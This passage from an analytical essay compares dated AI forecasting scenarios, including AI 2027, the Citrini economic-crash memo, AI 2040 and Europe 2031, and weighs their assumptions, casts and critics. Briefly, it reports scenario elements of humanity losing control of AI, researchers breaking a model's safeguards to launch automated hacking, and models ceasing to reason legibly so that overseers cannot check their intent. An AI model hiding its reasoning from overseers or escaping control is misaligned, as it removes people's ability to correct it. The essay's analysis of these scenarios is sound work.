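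Scenario training made forecasters more accurate than no training, and probability training helped more. Both differences are statistically significant, though the evidence for the gap between the two kinds of training is weaker (p = 0.026). The two kinds of training also helped at different times. The table averages Mellers and colleagues' scores across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

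| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training reduced errors by about 9% in the first week of a question and by only 1–2% after that, while probability training reduced them by 11–14% throughout. Imagining different futures may help most when a question is new, before events have narrowed the possibilities. But these figures are simple averages of rounded numbers, and the significance tests for each period do not separate the two kinds of training, so the pattern could be partly chance.

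The organizers dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training, which again improved accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the tournament for four years and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11%.

The trial is easy to reconcile with Tetlock's earlier exercises, because its forecasters learned to avoid the mistakes his experts had made. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that scenario training included making sure that the probabilities of all options added up to 100%, examining assumptions, and thinking through best and worst cases. The trial tested these together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from imagining futures and how much from making the probabilities add up. It does show that a scenario exercise need not make forecasters worse if it teaches them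 to check their probabilities.

Relying on how often similar events have happened can also make forecasts worse. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One surprise is weak evidence against the training, which improved results over the whole set of questions. But writers of AI scenarios are often interested in events that have never happened, which may have no usual rate to start from.

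The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year, whereas AI scenarios often cover five years or more. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining the two methods by having forecasters write plausible futures and then judge how likely each one is. The tournament did not test that combination.

### Readers of AI stories

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether reading a dated AI scenario changes people's probability estimates or expected dates, though a few studies come close.

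*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the largest change, from a survey of 89 attendees before and after an event at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI, such as human extinction, rose from 50% to 70%. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. If scenarios work in the same way, they will mostly affect newcomers. But the attendees chose to come, their estimates were already unusually high, and they gave their second answers just after the event, when the arguments were fresh. Soares is also not a neutral observer, because he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI.

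A date alone seems to have much less effect. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told them that human-level AI might arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Most did not change their minds about when automation would affect them or what the government should do about it, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. The date slightly affected how worried people were, but accounts of the study differ on the direction. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports slightly more worry about the earlier dates, while ScienceBlog reports more about the later ones.

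The two studies differed in their participants, questions and kinds of persuasion, so they do not support the conclusion that people need a story before they take a date seriously. Alexander hoped AI 2027 would provide roughly that kind of story.

Reading experiments could separate these influences. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes one in which people answer questions about AI, read a packet of articles and then answer again. It mainly tests whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks to check whether a single reading session can change views at all. However, that packet contains articles rather than a month-by-month story.

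The older experiments leave the same gap. Tversky and Kahneman added one cause to one outcome, but a scenario like AI 2027 contains dozens of linked events. The effect might grow with each added event, level off once readers have a cause in mind, or even reverse, since a longer story gives a sceptical reader more chances to find something absurd. Tversky and Kahneman also gave every event in the Istanbul questions the same deadline, the end of 1983, so the results do not show whether "March 2027" is more convincing than "within a few years".

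A direct test would randomly give some people a scenario, others a plain list of its claims with the same dates, and the rest an unrelated text. Everyone would then estimate when the main milestones will arrive and how likely the outcome is, immediately and again some months later. Moving all the dates back five years in half the copies would show whether readers adopt whatever dates they are given.

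## Why scenario writers confine the story to a few actors

Most dated AI scenarios follow only a few actors closely. AI 2027 is mainly about OpenBrain, its Chinese rival DeepCent and the American government. Other American AI companies stay three to nine months behind OpenBrain and have little influence on events.

### A race with one leader

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented the companies to avoid singling out a real one, which explains the made-up names but not why only one company leads. They also wanted the story to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, and accepted that it would then show only one of many possible futures.

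The team wrote the whole scenario twice, one period at a time, and more than 100 people commented on it. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which 8–14 people each pursue the goals of an assigned role.

These games have more decision-makers than the published story, and their outcomes vary a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they begin in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team chose this moment because it is the last one that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most games end in superintelligence. In some, governments pay no attention and the leading company takes power; in others, Taiwan is invaded; and in a few, a world war breaks out.

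The small cast is easiest to defend in the first two years of the story. The team thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before AI research is partly automated, so the story loses little by leaving them out. That defence no longer works after April 2027, because the team expects governments to consider extreme moves from then on.

Max Harms, who wrote the MIRI essay on AI 2027, thinks the real world would be more chaotic than the scenario, with more actors that matter. He expects OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to stay close together because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and some companies spy. Companies also have to release good models to attract staff and investors, so Harms doubts that any of them could keep a far better system secret for long. He objects much less to the scenario's single Chinese company, because he expects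 Beijing to centralize its AI projects anyway.

AI 2027 predicts that the leading company's lead will grow once its own AI speeds up its research. Whether it is fair to simplify the story to one front-runner depends on whether this effect is stronger than the leakage of ideas between companies.

Harms also gives his own version of 2027, in which no company is clearly ahead by late summer. China may have caught up despite having fewer chips, and it may also have blockaded Taiwan. Stray AI agents earn money online, partly by begging, and many people believe that AIs are persons who deserve rights. Despite these differences, Harms expects progress to be only slightly slower than in AI 2027, and his most likely year for humanity losing control is 2028.

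His objection matters more for the ending. Slowing down AI is fairly simple for a government if one company is months ahead of the rest, but much harder if three or four companies are level and none trusts the others.

### The Citrini memo's spiral

The Citrini memo is narrow in a different way. It covers American companies, workers, consumers and lenders, and hardly describes the AI systems that cause the economic trouble. Citrini Research assumes that AI keeps improving and asks whether that could hurt the economy. The firm says it wrote the memo because few people had explored this possibility and investors should prepare for unlikely but severe losses.

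The crisis develops in these steps:

1. In late 2025, coding agents become good enough to make a rough copy of the business software that companies rent. During 2026, customers use this as a threat to get discounts, in one case of 30%.
2. Software companies lose revenue, cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers cut staff too. Because software companies charge per user, a customer that dismisses 15% of its employees also cancels 15% of its licences.
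3. In early 2027, AI shopping agents start to compare prices for consumers and avoid card fees. Delivery apps, insurers, estate agents and card companies lose business that had depended on customers' habits or impatience.
4. Dismissed professionals spend less. Many take low-paid work, which pushes down wages there as well. The memo's example is a product manager who earned $180,000 and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. People who still have good jobs save more because they are afraid.
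5. Companies with falling sales buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more dismissals.
6. Software companies default on their loans from the third quarter of 2027. Life insurers hold much of this debt, and the stock market crashes in November. By June 2028, stocks are 38% below their peak, unemployment is 10.2%, and lenders have begun to worry about $13 trillion of mortgages.

The memo claims that this loop has "no natural brake". In an ordinary downturn, companies stop investing, which eventually corrects the excess. In this loop, they pay for AI with money they used to spend on staff, so AI spending can grow while total spending falls. In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI.

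The example also shows a gap in the memo's argument, which emphasizes the wealth of AI's owners but hardly discusses what they do with it. Employees lose $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million stays with the company. Demand falls only if the recipients spend or invest less of this money than the employees did.

The memo's estimate that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4% also looks high. The memo estimates that white-collar workers account for about 75% of such spending. If the 2% who lose their jobs are typical white-collar workers and stop this spending altogether, the direct loss is 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5%. The rest must come from job losses among the highest earners and from people who still have work but spend less out of fear. The memo mentions both, but gives no evidence that these effects would be large enough.

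### Citadel Securities' reply

The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), two days after the memo. It argues that AI may improve itself ever faster without companies adopting it ever faster. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, because reorganizing a business is expensive and regulators get involved. In survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share of people who used AI daily at work was fairly stable. Unemployment was 4.28%, and job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year.

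Flight also lists forces that could break the spiral. If companies automated very quickly, they would drive up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. Lower prices would let consumers buy more. Owners would spend or invest some of their profits, and governments would tax and redistribute some of the rest. He concludes that AI would cause a lasting fall in demand only if adoption sped up, AI replaced nearly all labour, computing power grew without limit, and neither investment nor government spending could fill the gap.

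The point about adoption seems the most damaging because it applies to the memo's dates. If the same spiral took fifteen years, workers would have time to retrain and governments would have time to respond. But the data from early 2026 were weak evidence against the memo's story. White-collar job postings don't collapse in the memo until late 2026, so rising postings in February are compatible with it.

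The point about prices is also good. In the memo, the commission for a home buyer's agent falls from 2.5–3% to under 1%, which saves the buyer or seller at least $7,500 on a $500,000 home. The memo includes the agent's loss but leaves out this saving, and it treats card fees and insurance premiums in much the same way.

Flight's list of conditions is too strict, however. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009, when machines were nowhere near replacing all labour. The conditions may be the right ones for a permanent slump, but the memo describes a crisis that is two years old. Citadel Securities also objects that demand cannot collapse while measured output rises, since every dollar of output is someone's spending. This counts against what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households. The objection doesn't rule out the crash, because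 real GDP is falling by early 2027 in the memo. The memo is inconsistent here, as it later says that "the output is still there".

The memo also includes the government. In its scenario, Congress is still arguing in June 2028 about a bill to support displaced workers, partly paid for by a tax on AI computing. This explicit assumption is doubtful, because Congress passed a huge relief package within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns in 2020, and June 2028 is five months before a presidential election.

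Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that a more sympathetic critic, the investor Paul Kedrosky, compared the memo's world to the Engels' pause, when British output per head grew but wages stagnated in the late 18th and early 19th centuries. The economist Robert Allen, who named the pause, thinks America has been in a similar one since the early 1970s. The comparison makes it easier to believe that workers would miss out on the gains from AI, but it does not support the memo's crash, because Britain's economy kept growing.

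### The market reaction and the early evidence

In *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial technology newsletter, Linas credits the memo with moving the Dow Jones index by 821 points. DoorDash fell 6.6%, the investment firm KKR 9% and IBM nearly 13%. Bloomberg suggested only that the memo might have been part of the cause. The individual shares support this more cautious account, because IBM fell furthest of the three but does not appear in the memo. DoorDash is the memo's main example of a doomed business, and KKR appears in its section on life insurers.

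The reaction isn't evidence of whether the memo is right, but it shows a risk of naming real companies, which the AI 2027 team avoided doing. Naming them does let readers check the memo against the companies' results.

The memo also makes several claims about the whole economy in 2026, well before the crash. By October the S&P 500 is close to 8,000, and job openings have fallen below 5.5 million, 15% fewer than a year earlier. Output per hour grows at rates not seen since the 1950s. The productivity claim is the most useful test, because output per hour must rise sharply if companies replace many workers without producing less. A stock market boom would be weak evidence for the memo's scenario, since people who expect AI to make everyone richer also predict one.

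Workers' share of income was already falling when the memo came out. Lichtenberg cites analysts at the Bank of America Institute, who wrote in February 2026 that recent productivity gains had gone to profits while labour income fell steadily as a share of American GDP. But the memo's scenario depends on a much faster fall. By its figures, labour's share took 50 years to drop from 64% to 56%, then drops to 46% in the four years to 2028.

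The early evidence on jobs gives the memo less support. Job growth had been weak for a few years, but Lichtenberg takes this as a sign that companies thought they had hired too many people, which could explain the weakness without AI. Flight's forward-looking indicators of the labour market were improving.

None of this tests the crash itself. The next events in the memo are a recession by the second quarter of 2027 and 487,000 new unemployment claims in one week of the third quarter.

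### Scenarios with a wider scope

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, which came out shortly before AI 2027, covers far more of the world. Its three instalments describe AI companies, American and Chinese politics, jobs, popular culture, AI-led cults, theoretical physics and robot factories on Mars. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a good alternative to its own scenario and names Laine's as one that would qualify.

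AI progress also has slower effects in Laine's story. In the early 2030s the economy grows by about 5% a year, and people still make the strategic decisions because AI is only about as good as humans at long tasks with no clear measure of success. One reader complained that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Laine replied that it does not slow down, but that the AIs have to wait for expensive experiments and the rest of the economy no longer has much use for extra intelligence.

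A scenario that covers more has less room to defend each claim. By 2027 in Laine's story, researchers know how to train an AI so that people can still change its goals later. This would solve one of the central problems of AI safety, but Laine gives it only a few sentences, and readers asked for the reasoning. Another reader objected to the story's breakthrough in physics, because testing a theory of quantum gravity would need energies far beyond any foreseeable experiment. Laine admitted he was not an expert and said the breakthrough was a new mathematical framework, not a final theory. Even with this breadth, the story leaves out the AI companies from the mid-2030s on, as Laine pointed out.

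The Centre for Future Generations instead spread its coverage over five stories. Its researchers began with 25 factors that might change policy decisions and cut them to nine by removing those that mostly caused or followed from the others. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The researchers discarded the inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant ones and grouped the rest into about ten types, which they later reworked into the final five. They decided against giving each scenario a probability because they wanted policymakers to take every future seriously.

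One of the factors the Centre removed was a large rise in American unemployment, defined as at least five percentage points, on the grounds that it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The rise in the Citrini memo is nearly six points, so the memo's whole subject is a side effect in the Centre's scheme. This is a reasonable choice for planners who want distinct futures, but it can hide feedback, such as mass unemployment provoking a political backlash that stops AI development.

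Each scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* opens with a list of baseline assumptions. The Plateau scenario assumes that AI companies run out of good training data, AI agents fail at long tasks, businesses take years to adopt AI and investors lose interest. A fictional company, FrontierAI, then bets on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending, the result is disappointing, AI shares collapse, and cheap, modest AI tools spread widely. In the other, the training run succeeds, a competitor gives away a similar model, and in December 2027 a group of researchers breaks that model's safeguards, setting off a wave of automated hacking.

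AI models and agents improved rapidly throughout 2026, so the first two assumptions have already proved wrong. Because the Centre wrote them down, readers can see which parts of the story no longer hold. Much like AI 2027, Plateau follows a couple of invented companies and the large powers. The full set covers more because its five stories start from different assumptions.

### AI 2040 and its two governments

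AI 2040 depends on two governments. Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten that America is wise "by narrative fiat" in the scenario, while every other country has to act believably and may try to cheat.

Under the central agreement, America and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use, and the team estimates that they could find 98.5%. The chips then go to data centres that both countries can inspect. The team calculates that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, which is one reason the delay cannot last for ever. Another is that treaties tend to break down.

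From the early 2030s the two countries train stronger AIs together. In the middle of the decade they pause when the AIs match the most brilliant humans, and use them to work on safety. Around 2040 they give trusted AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander concedes that this last step comes so quickly only "for narrative flow", and that it could wait until 2100.

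This is a slowdown only by the standards of AI 2027. To share the gains, the American government pays every citizen a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Even so, most objections to the plan concern its politics. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The reader also noted that the government never takes over the AI companies, although it has the legal power to do so and voters dislike the companies. Leaders have no reason to make a deal with China unless they believe superintelligence is coming and dangerous, and if they believe that, they will not leave it in private hands.

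The argument for expecting nationalization is good but not conclusive. Governments let private companies build warplanes and run nuclear power stations under strict rules, and could treat AI the same way. Still, the scenario would be more convincing if it explained why nationalization does not happen.

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a reader warned that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controlling chips useless. Someone replied that the plan also tries to slow down research on better methods. The reader wanted legal limits on what researchers may tell each other, but one of the plan's writers worried that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

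The team does not oversell the plan, which is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". Hamamoto, writing for the consultancy TIMEWELL, finds that slogan less than confident.

### Stated and inferred reasons

The writers' stated reasons differ, and only some of them concern the size of the cast.

| Scenario | Main actors | Taken as given | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One American company, one Chinese rival, the American government | One company has a clear lead | To be concrete without singling out real companies |
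| Citrini memo | American companies, workers, consumers and lenders | AI keeps improving and Congress acts too slowly | To explore a neglected risk |
| The Centre's five scenarios | AI companies and governments | A separate list for each story | To give policymakers a manageable set |
| AI 2040 | The American and Chinese governments | America makes good decisions | To recommend a plan |

The British Government Office for Science leaves any action by the British government out of its scenarios because officials are supposed to use them to test what the government should do.

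Scenario writers sometimes leave out ideas that their audience might reject. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI 2040 team moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because they might put off policymakers in Washington. When a reader asked why an alternative plan did not include technology to make people more intelligent, one of the writers answered that it seemed less important than others thought and that the subject would annoy many people. These decisions are sensible for persuading officials, but they also make the future look more normal than the writers expect it to be.

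Readers have to infer any other reasons, and expertise is probably one. AI 2027 is about an AI company, the American government and computing power, which fits its writers' backgrounds. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Thomas Larsen founded an AI policy organization and Romeo Dean specializes in forecasting AI chips. Citrini Research, which advises investors, wrote about markets. Writers who go outside their expertise can run into difficulty, as Laine did with physics. The sharpest criticism of AI 2040 has been about politics, where its writers have less experience than in forecasting AI.

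Length is another likely reason. Three actors have three pairwise relationships, but ten have 45. The AI Futures Project tests its drafts by asking whether every actor has responded sensibly to what the others are doing, which soon becomes impractical as actors are added. AI 2040 already runs to 90 pages plus more than a dozen supplements.

Writers may also choose actors who can do something about the problem. In AI 2027, American officials and the heads of AI companies can affect events, whereas the government of Portugal could do little. Fear of being wrong seems a weaker motive for keeping the cast small. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid errors would not publish monthly predictions or, as Citrini Research did, give a figure for Mastercard's revenue growth in early 2027.

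### When a smaller story is more probable

A writer can safely leave out only those subjects that would not change the story's events. AI 2027 can leave out most of the world's parliaments partly because it moves so fast. If AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, few parliaments have time to pass a law that matters. With a slower takeoff, parliaments, courts, unions and voters would all have time to act. AI 2027 uses earlier dates than its writers' median forecasts, and later dates would give more actors a chance to intervene. A writer who sets the events later should probably include more actors.

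The story could reach automated coding without giving OpenBrain a lead, as Harms's version does with several companies evenly matched. But without that lead, the choice between slowing down and racing on would look quite different, so the simplification is harmless in the first half of the story but hides an assumption in the second.

The Citrini memo's narrow focus leaves out more. Its crash depends on what the owners of AI do with their profits and what consumers do with the money they save, but the memo covers neither. Readers who see only shrinking companies and laid-off workers will find the collapse more likely than readers who also consider where the money goes.

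Planning around a single story is risky even if its assumptions are reasonable. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that people who do so are more likely to cling to their first estimate of a risk. The AI Futures Project considers this perhaps the greatest danger of its method. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures and wants to write more scenarios with different starting points.

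AI 2040 openly states its largest assumption, a wise American government, so readers can judge how likely that is. It treats the rest of the world less carefully. In Alexander's summary, other countries join the agreement as observers without a real vote, because they cannot do much with AI anyway. Yet Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and the machines for making them come from the Netherlands. The agreement needs both countries to cooperate for more than ten years. A version set in The Hague, or one that covers a whole continent as *Europe 2031* does, would have to explain why they do.

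## Europe 2031: a scenario confined to one continent

*Europe 2031* follows the AI race from the perspective of Europe, which is losing it. Its seven authors, who include AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, did most of the work in their free time. According to the project's question page (Europe 2031, 2026), the Arq Foundation, where two of them work, gave limited funding for things like the website, and no money came from the AI industry. The story came out on 11 June 2026 and is 18,000 words long, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026).

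The two main characters, Caroline Dubois and Christian Vogt, met as exchange students in California. Dubois, a 28-year-old French official, works on digital technology in the European Commission's trade department. Vogt, a German, runs an AI startup in San Francisco. He texts her what the people building AI expect, and she tries to interest her superiors in it, mostly without success.

In Europe 2031, the events from January 2025 to June 2026 are real, and only the characters' personal stories are invented. The heading "The Scenario" clearly marks where speculation begins, and made-up companies then replace the real ones: Atlas leads in America, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China. The main story ends in March 2031, and an epilogue is set in 2034. Readers who recognize the first eighteen months as real news may also trust the account of the next five years, although accuracy about the past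 is little evidence that the forecast is right.

### From missing data centres to an ultimatum

In September 2026 the French president and the German chancellor announce a plan for European AI. Their technical advisers wanted to free data-centre builders from almost all regulation, but the leaders choose a milder package of more public data centres, €2 billion for a research institute, and a proposed law requiring critical public services to use only European cloud and AI software by 2032. Helios is well behind Atlas, so the law would commit those services to weaker tools.

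The drawbacks appear in June 2027, when Zimo publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. (Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it.) Criminals use it to lock hospitals, universities and regional governments out of their computers, and organizations that bought only European defences pay ransoms. America and China then restrict the publication of powerful models. The restrictions slow the attacks but leave Europe more dependent on American companies.

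In May 2028 Washington forces the Dutch to end ASML's remaining exports of older chipmaking machines to China, and Europe gets nothing in return. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. That summer a new kind of AI model brings a jump in ability. The American economy is growing by 3.8% and Europe's by 1.6%. The story gives three reasons for the gap: Americans own the AI companies, American businesses adopt AI more aggressively, and European labour law leaves employers paying both for AI and for staff they no longer need. An old classmate of Caroline's works three hours a day, lets her AI agents do the rest, and has taken up gardening.

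By April 2029 computing power is so scarce that America rations it by country. Close allies, including the Netherlands, may buy as much as they like, while China, Russia and Iran get nothing. About 100 countries in between, including most of Europe, may together use no more than 25% of any American provider's frontier inference (running the most advanced models for customers). Europeans alone had been using almost that much, so their access roughly halves. The EU considers retaliating, but the vote fails. The Netherlands, which is exempt from the cap, is one of the countries opposed.

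European companies now pay more for less AI and lose business to American rivals. In 2030 Atlas, by then worth $13 trillion, takes over Germany's largest carmaker, whose market value has fallen to €18 billion. Atlas wants its factories for building robots. Tax receipts fall, welfare costs rise, and servicing the French debt takes more than 12% of the budget. Chinese state funds start lending to southern Europe. In March 2031 Washington demands a controlling vote over ASML's output and customers, and threatens to cut Europe off from American AI. China threatens to restrict rare earths and robots if the Dutch agree to the demand.

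The main story stops while six European leaders are still deciding, although Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, writes that the EU caves. In the epilogue Caroline says "we screwed up royally with ASML", but never gives the terms of a deal.

### How much computing power Europe has

The numbers behind this decline come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which expects the capacity of the world's AI data centres to grow from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. It draws on the forecast behind AI 2027, which had 435 GW by 2030, but lowers it because it expects bottlenecks, mainly in lithography, to slow growth. Capacity now multiplies by about 2.2 each year, and *Compute Forecast* expects that factor to fall to 1.25 by 2031. As a check, it estimates that half of the world's most advanced lithography machines could produce enough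 chips for 390–430 GW between 2026 and 2031.

Europe's data centre capacity grows from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, if companies build most of what they have announced. Its share of the world total rises from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then drops back to slightly above 5%. China ends with about 15% and the United States with a little under 70%.

The American share was 80% in June 2026, so it falls even as America gains power over Europe. Europe's own share hardly changes over the five years. Its position worsens because businesses come to need AI, which is in short supply. This makes it less obvious that the larger share Europe 2031 proposes, 15% by 2031, would rescue Europe.

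### The choice of subject

Europe 2031 focuses "almost exclusively on European sovereignty", and its writers acknowledge that some of the subjects they only touch on are arguably more pressing. They chose this focus because they think Europe must keep its agency and leverage to do anything at all, including reducing the risks of AI. They do not say that they narrowed the story to make it more believable.

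"Europe 2031" draws on its writers' careers between AI and European policy, and it thanks two advisers whose knowledge of politics and institutions made the story more realistic. In the failed vote on retaliation, for example, Poland and the Baltic states vote no because they fear Russia, and Italy abstains. Readers who know EU politics will find this familiar, and may then be less critical of the American rationing rule that led to the vote.

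Europe 2031 is about Europe and told from a European point of view, but it makes as many claims about the rest of the world as a global scenario would. In the year-by-year summary on its website, almost every turning point after 2026 starts outside Europe: a Chinese company publishes a model, two governments restrict such models, Washington rations AI, an American company buys carmakers, and Washington demands ASML. Europe mostly reacts, so the scenario is only as probable as its version of American and Chinese politics.

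Europe 2031 does not explain how people keep the AIs broadly under control, though its plot depends on it. This omission is harder to defend than the others because the writers believe there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, in the worst cases causing human extinction. In the story, AI models stop reasoning in words that people can read in August 2028, and safety researchers are alarmed because they can no longer check what the models intend. No disaster follows, and in 2034 an AI interviewer asks Caroline about her years in Brussels.

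### How fast AI can advance in a European story

One commenter said the plot depends on three conditions. AI must be so powerful that lacking the best models would devastate an economy, and rival models must be too far behind the best ones to limit the damage. Superintelligence must also not arrive, because the abundance it brought would make competition between economies irrelevant.

These conditions set a lower and an upper limit on how fast AI can advance in the story. If AI advanced slowly, models eighteen months old would still be good enough for most offices, and being behind would do Europe little harm. By November 2028 in the story, American labs are improving their algorithms more than twice as fast as humans alone could. At double speed, eighteen months of progress equals three years at the old pace, so Helios has fallen much further behind in ability although its delay in months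 has grown only slightly.

European institutions set the upper limit on the scenario's pace. The legal assessment before the retaliation vote takes four months, and a debt crisis needs years of weak tax receipts. AI 2027 puts about a year between automated coding and superintelligence. If Atlas automated its coding in November 2028, when AI agents already write most of its code, and then kept to that schedule, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2029, a few months after the vote and before Atlas had bought any carmaker. Nobody would need ASML's consent by 2031, or at least the story would have to explain why a superintelligence still did.

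A writer who wants European decisions to matter has to leave Europe time to make them, which limits how fast AI can advance in the scenario. A fast takeoff would be over before the European Commission had finished consulting. If AI were delayed by five years, Europe's failure would need more explanation, because its new data centres would be running and governments would have had time to reform their labour laws.

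"Europe 2031" keeps the speed between these limits mainly by making computing power scarce. In 2028 only the shortage prevents even faster progress, and in 2029 it gives Washington a reason to ration computing power. This is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's simulations also sometimes stall for lack of computing power. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so labs that double their research speed can partly relieve their own shortage. The published forecast covers only hardware and does not estimate this effect.

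In *Europe 2031*, superintelligence is still "on the horizon" in March 2031. Eli Lifland's forecast from late 2025 gave automated coding an even chance of arriving by mid-2032, which makes the story's early years look fast. Its later years look slow compared with forecasts from November 2026 that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The scenario's arrival dates are not independent evidence about takeoff, because the plot could not work with very different ones.

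### The assumptions behind the decline

The story spread quickly in Brussels. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, the policy writer Frederike Kaltheuner says that within weeks, closed meetings moved from discussing how Europe could become sovereign to discussing how it could get the best American models, whatever that required. She shares the writers' impatience with EU policy but thinks their gripping story has hidden how much they assume.

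Another sympathetic reader similarly complained that someone could write an equally defensible story in which advances spread quickly to cheaper models, so that access to the newest ones hardly matters. The writers published their computing forecast and described its weaknesses, which partly answers this complaint. They published nothing comparable for the economy, so nobody can check where the growth rates of 3.8% and 1.6% come from.

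Kaltheuner identifies five premises:

1. AI matches the industrial revolution within years, and society adopts it just as quickly.
2. The best models have a real and lasting lead.
3. That lead makes money for the companies that own the models.
4. Economies that use the best models gain enough to justify the price.
5. Europe can become important in robotics and industrial AI.

She argues that all five premises must hold. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance, all five would hold only 33% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because the fifth premise, about Europe's ability to compete in robotics, matters only for the scenario's recommendations. If Europe cannot compete there either, its decline becomes more likely. The first premise also needs correcting, because the scenario does not require everyone to adopt AI quickly. Much of Europe's trouble in it comes from American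 companies reorganizing in months while European ones take years.

The second premise is the weakest. Fast progress does not guarantee a lasting lead, because competitors may progress just as fast. Kaltheuner cites measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which show the gap between the best models and those just behind shrinking from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. She concludes that the scenario depends on this trend breaking. "Europe 2031" does describe how that could happen, with the labs that have the most computing power using their own AI to speed up research and others unable to follow. This may turn out to be right, but the recent figures are evidence against it.

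The scenario also depends heavily on the 2027 restrictions on publishing model weights. Kaltheuner calls them a plot device and points out that free models are China's best means of spreading its AI abroad. If China kept publishing, Europe could run Chinese models on its own hardware. In early 2029 Chinese labs are less than a year behind the Americans and European models are almost two years behind, so without the restrictions Europe's disadvantage would be about half as large when the rationing starts. Beijing has a motive in the story, since the ransomware attacks make both governments nervous, but giving up such a useful export would be a large sacrifice.

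### What Europe could bargain with

Some critics think the story makes Europe too weak. Europe has a large, rich market and gets on better with both America and China than they do with each other. One commenter complained that ASML, which both countries need, appears at the end as something for Washington to seize, when it should be Europe's strongest source of leverage. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that Europe should build on its strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialized models.

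On the market question, co-author Daan Juijn told Science|Business that the EU's AI Act assumes American companies will not want to lose European customers. If computing power is very scarce, they can sell the same capacity elsewhere and have little reason to keep serving Europe. The disagreement is therefore largely about how scarce computing power will be. With spare capacity, companies would have reason to compete for European customers, and the EU could ask for something in return.

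In Europe 2031, the EU considers limiting ASML's service to chip factories in Arizona, then backs down. Europe 2031 also recommends a coalition of European countries with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, several of which control other parts of the supply chain. Its claim that Europe will fail to use its leverage is a judgment about politicians. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe thinks it unfair to describe EU policymakers as out of touch, and says people in the Commission understand the technology well. But Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface recognized the European habit of judging American methods too quickly.

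Kaltheuner also objects that the coalition's proposed members would compete for the same chips, since every chip that goes to a European data centre is one that Canada or South Korea does not get.

### The order of 12 June 2026

One day after the scenario was published, the US government cut off foreign access to two American AI models. Schaefer says it was two days, but the dates show it was one. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which was mostly for vetted organizations. DW reports that both models had come out on 9 June.

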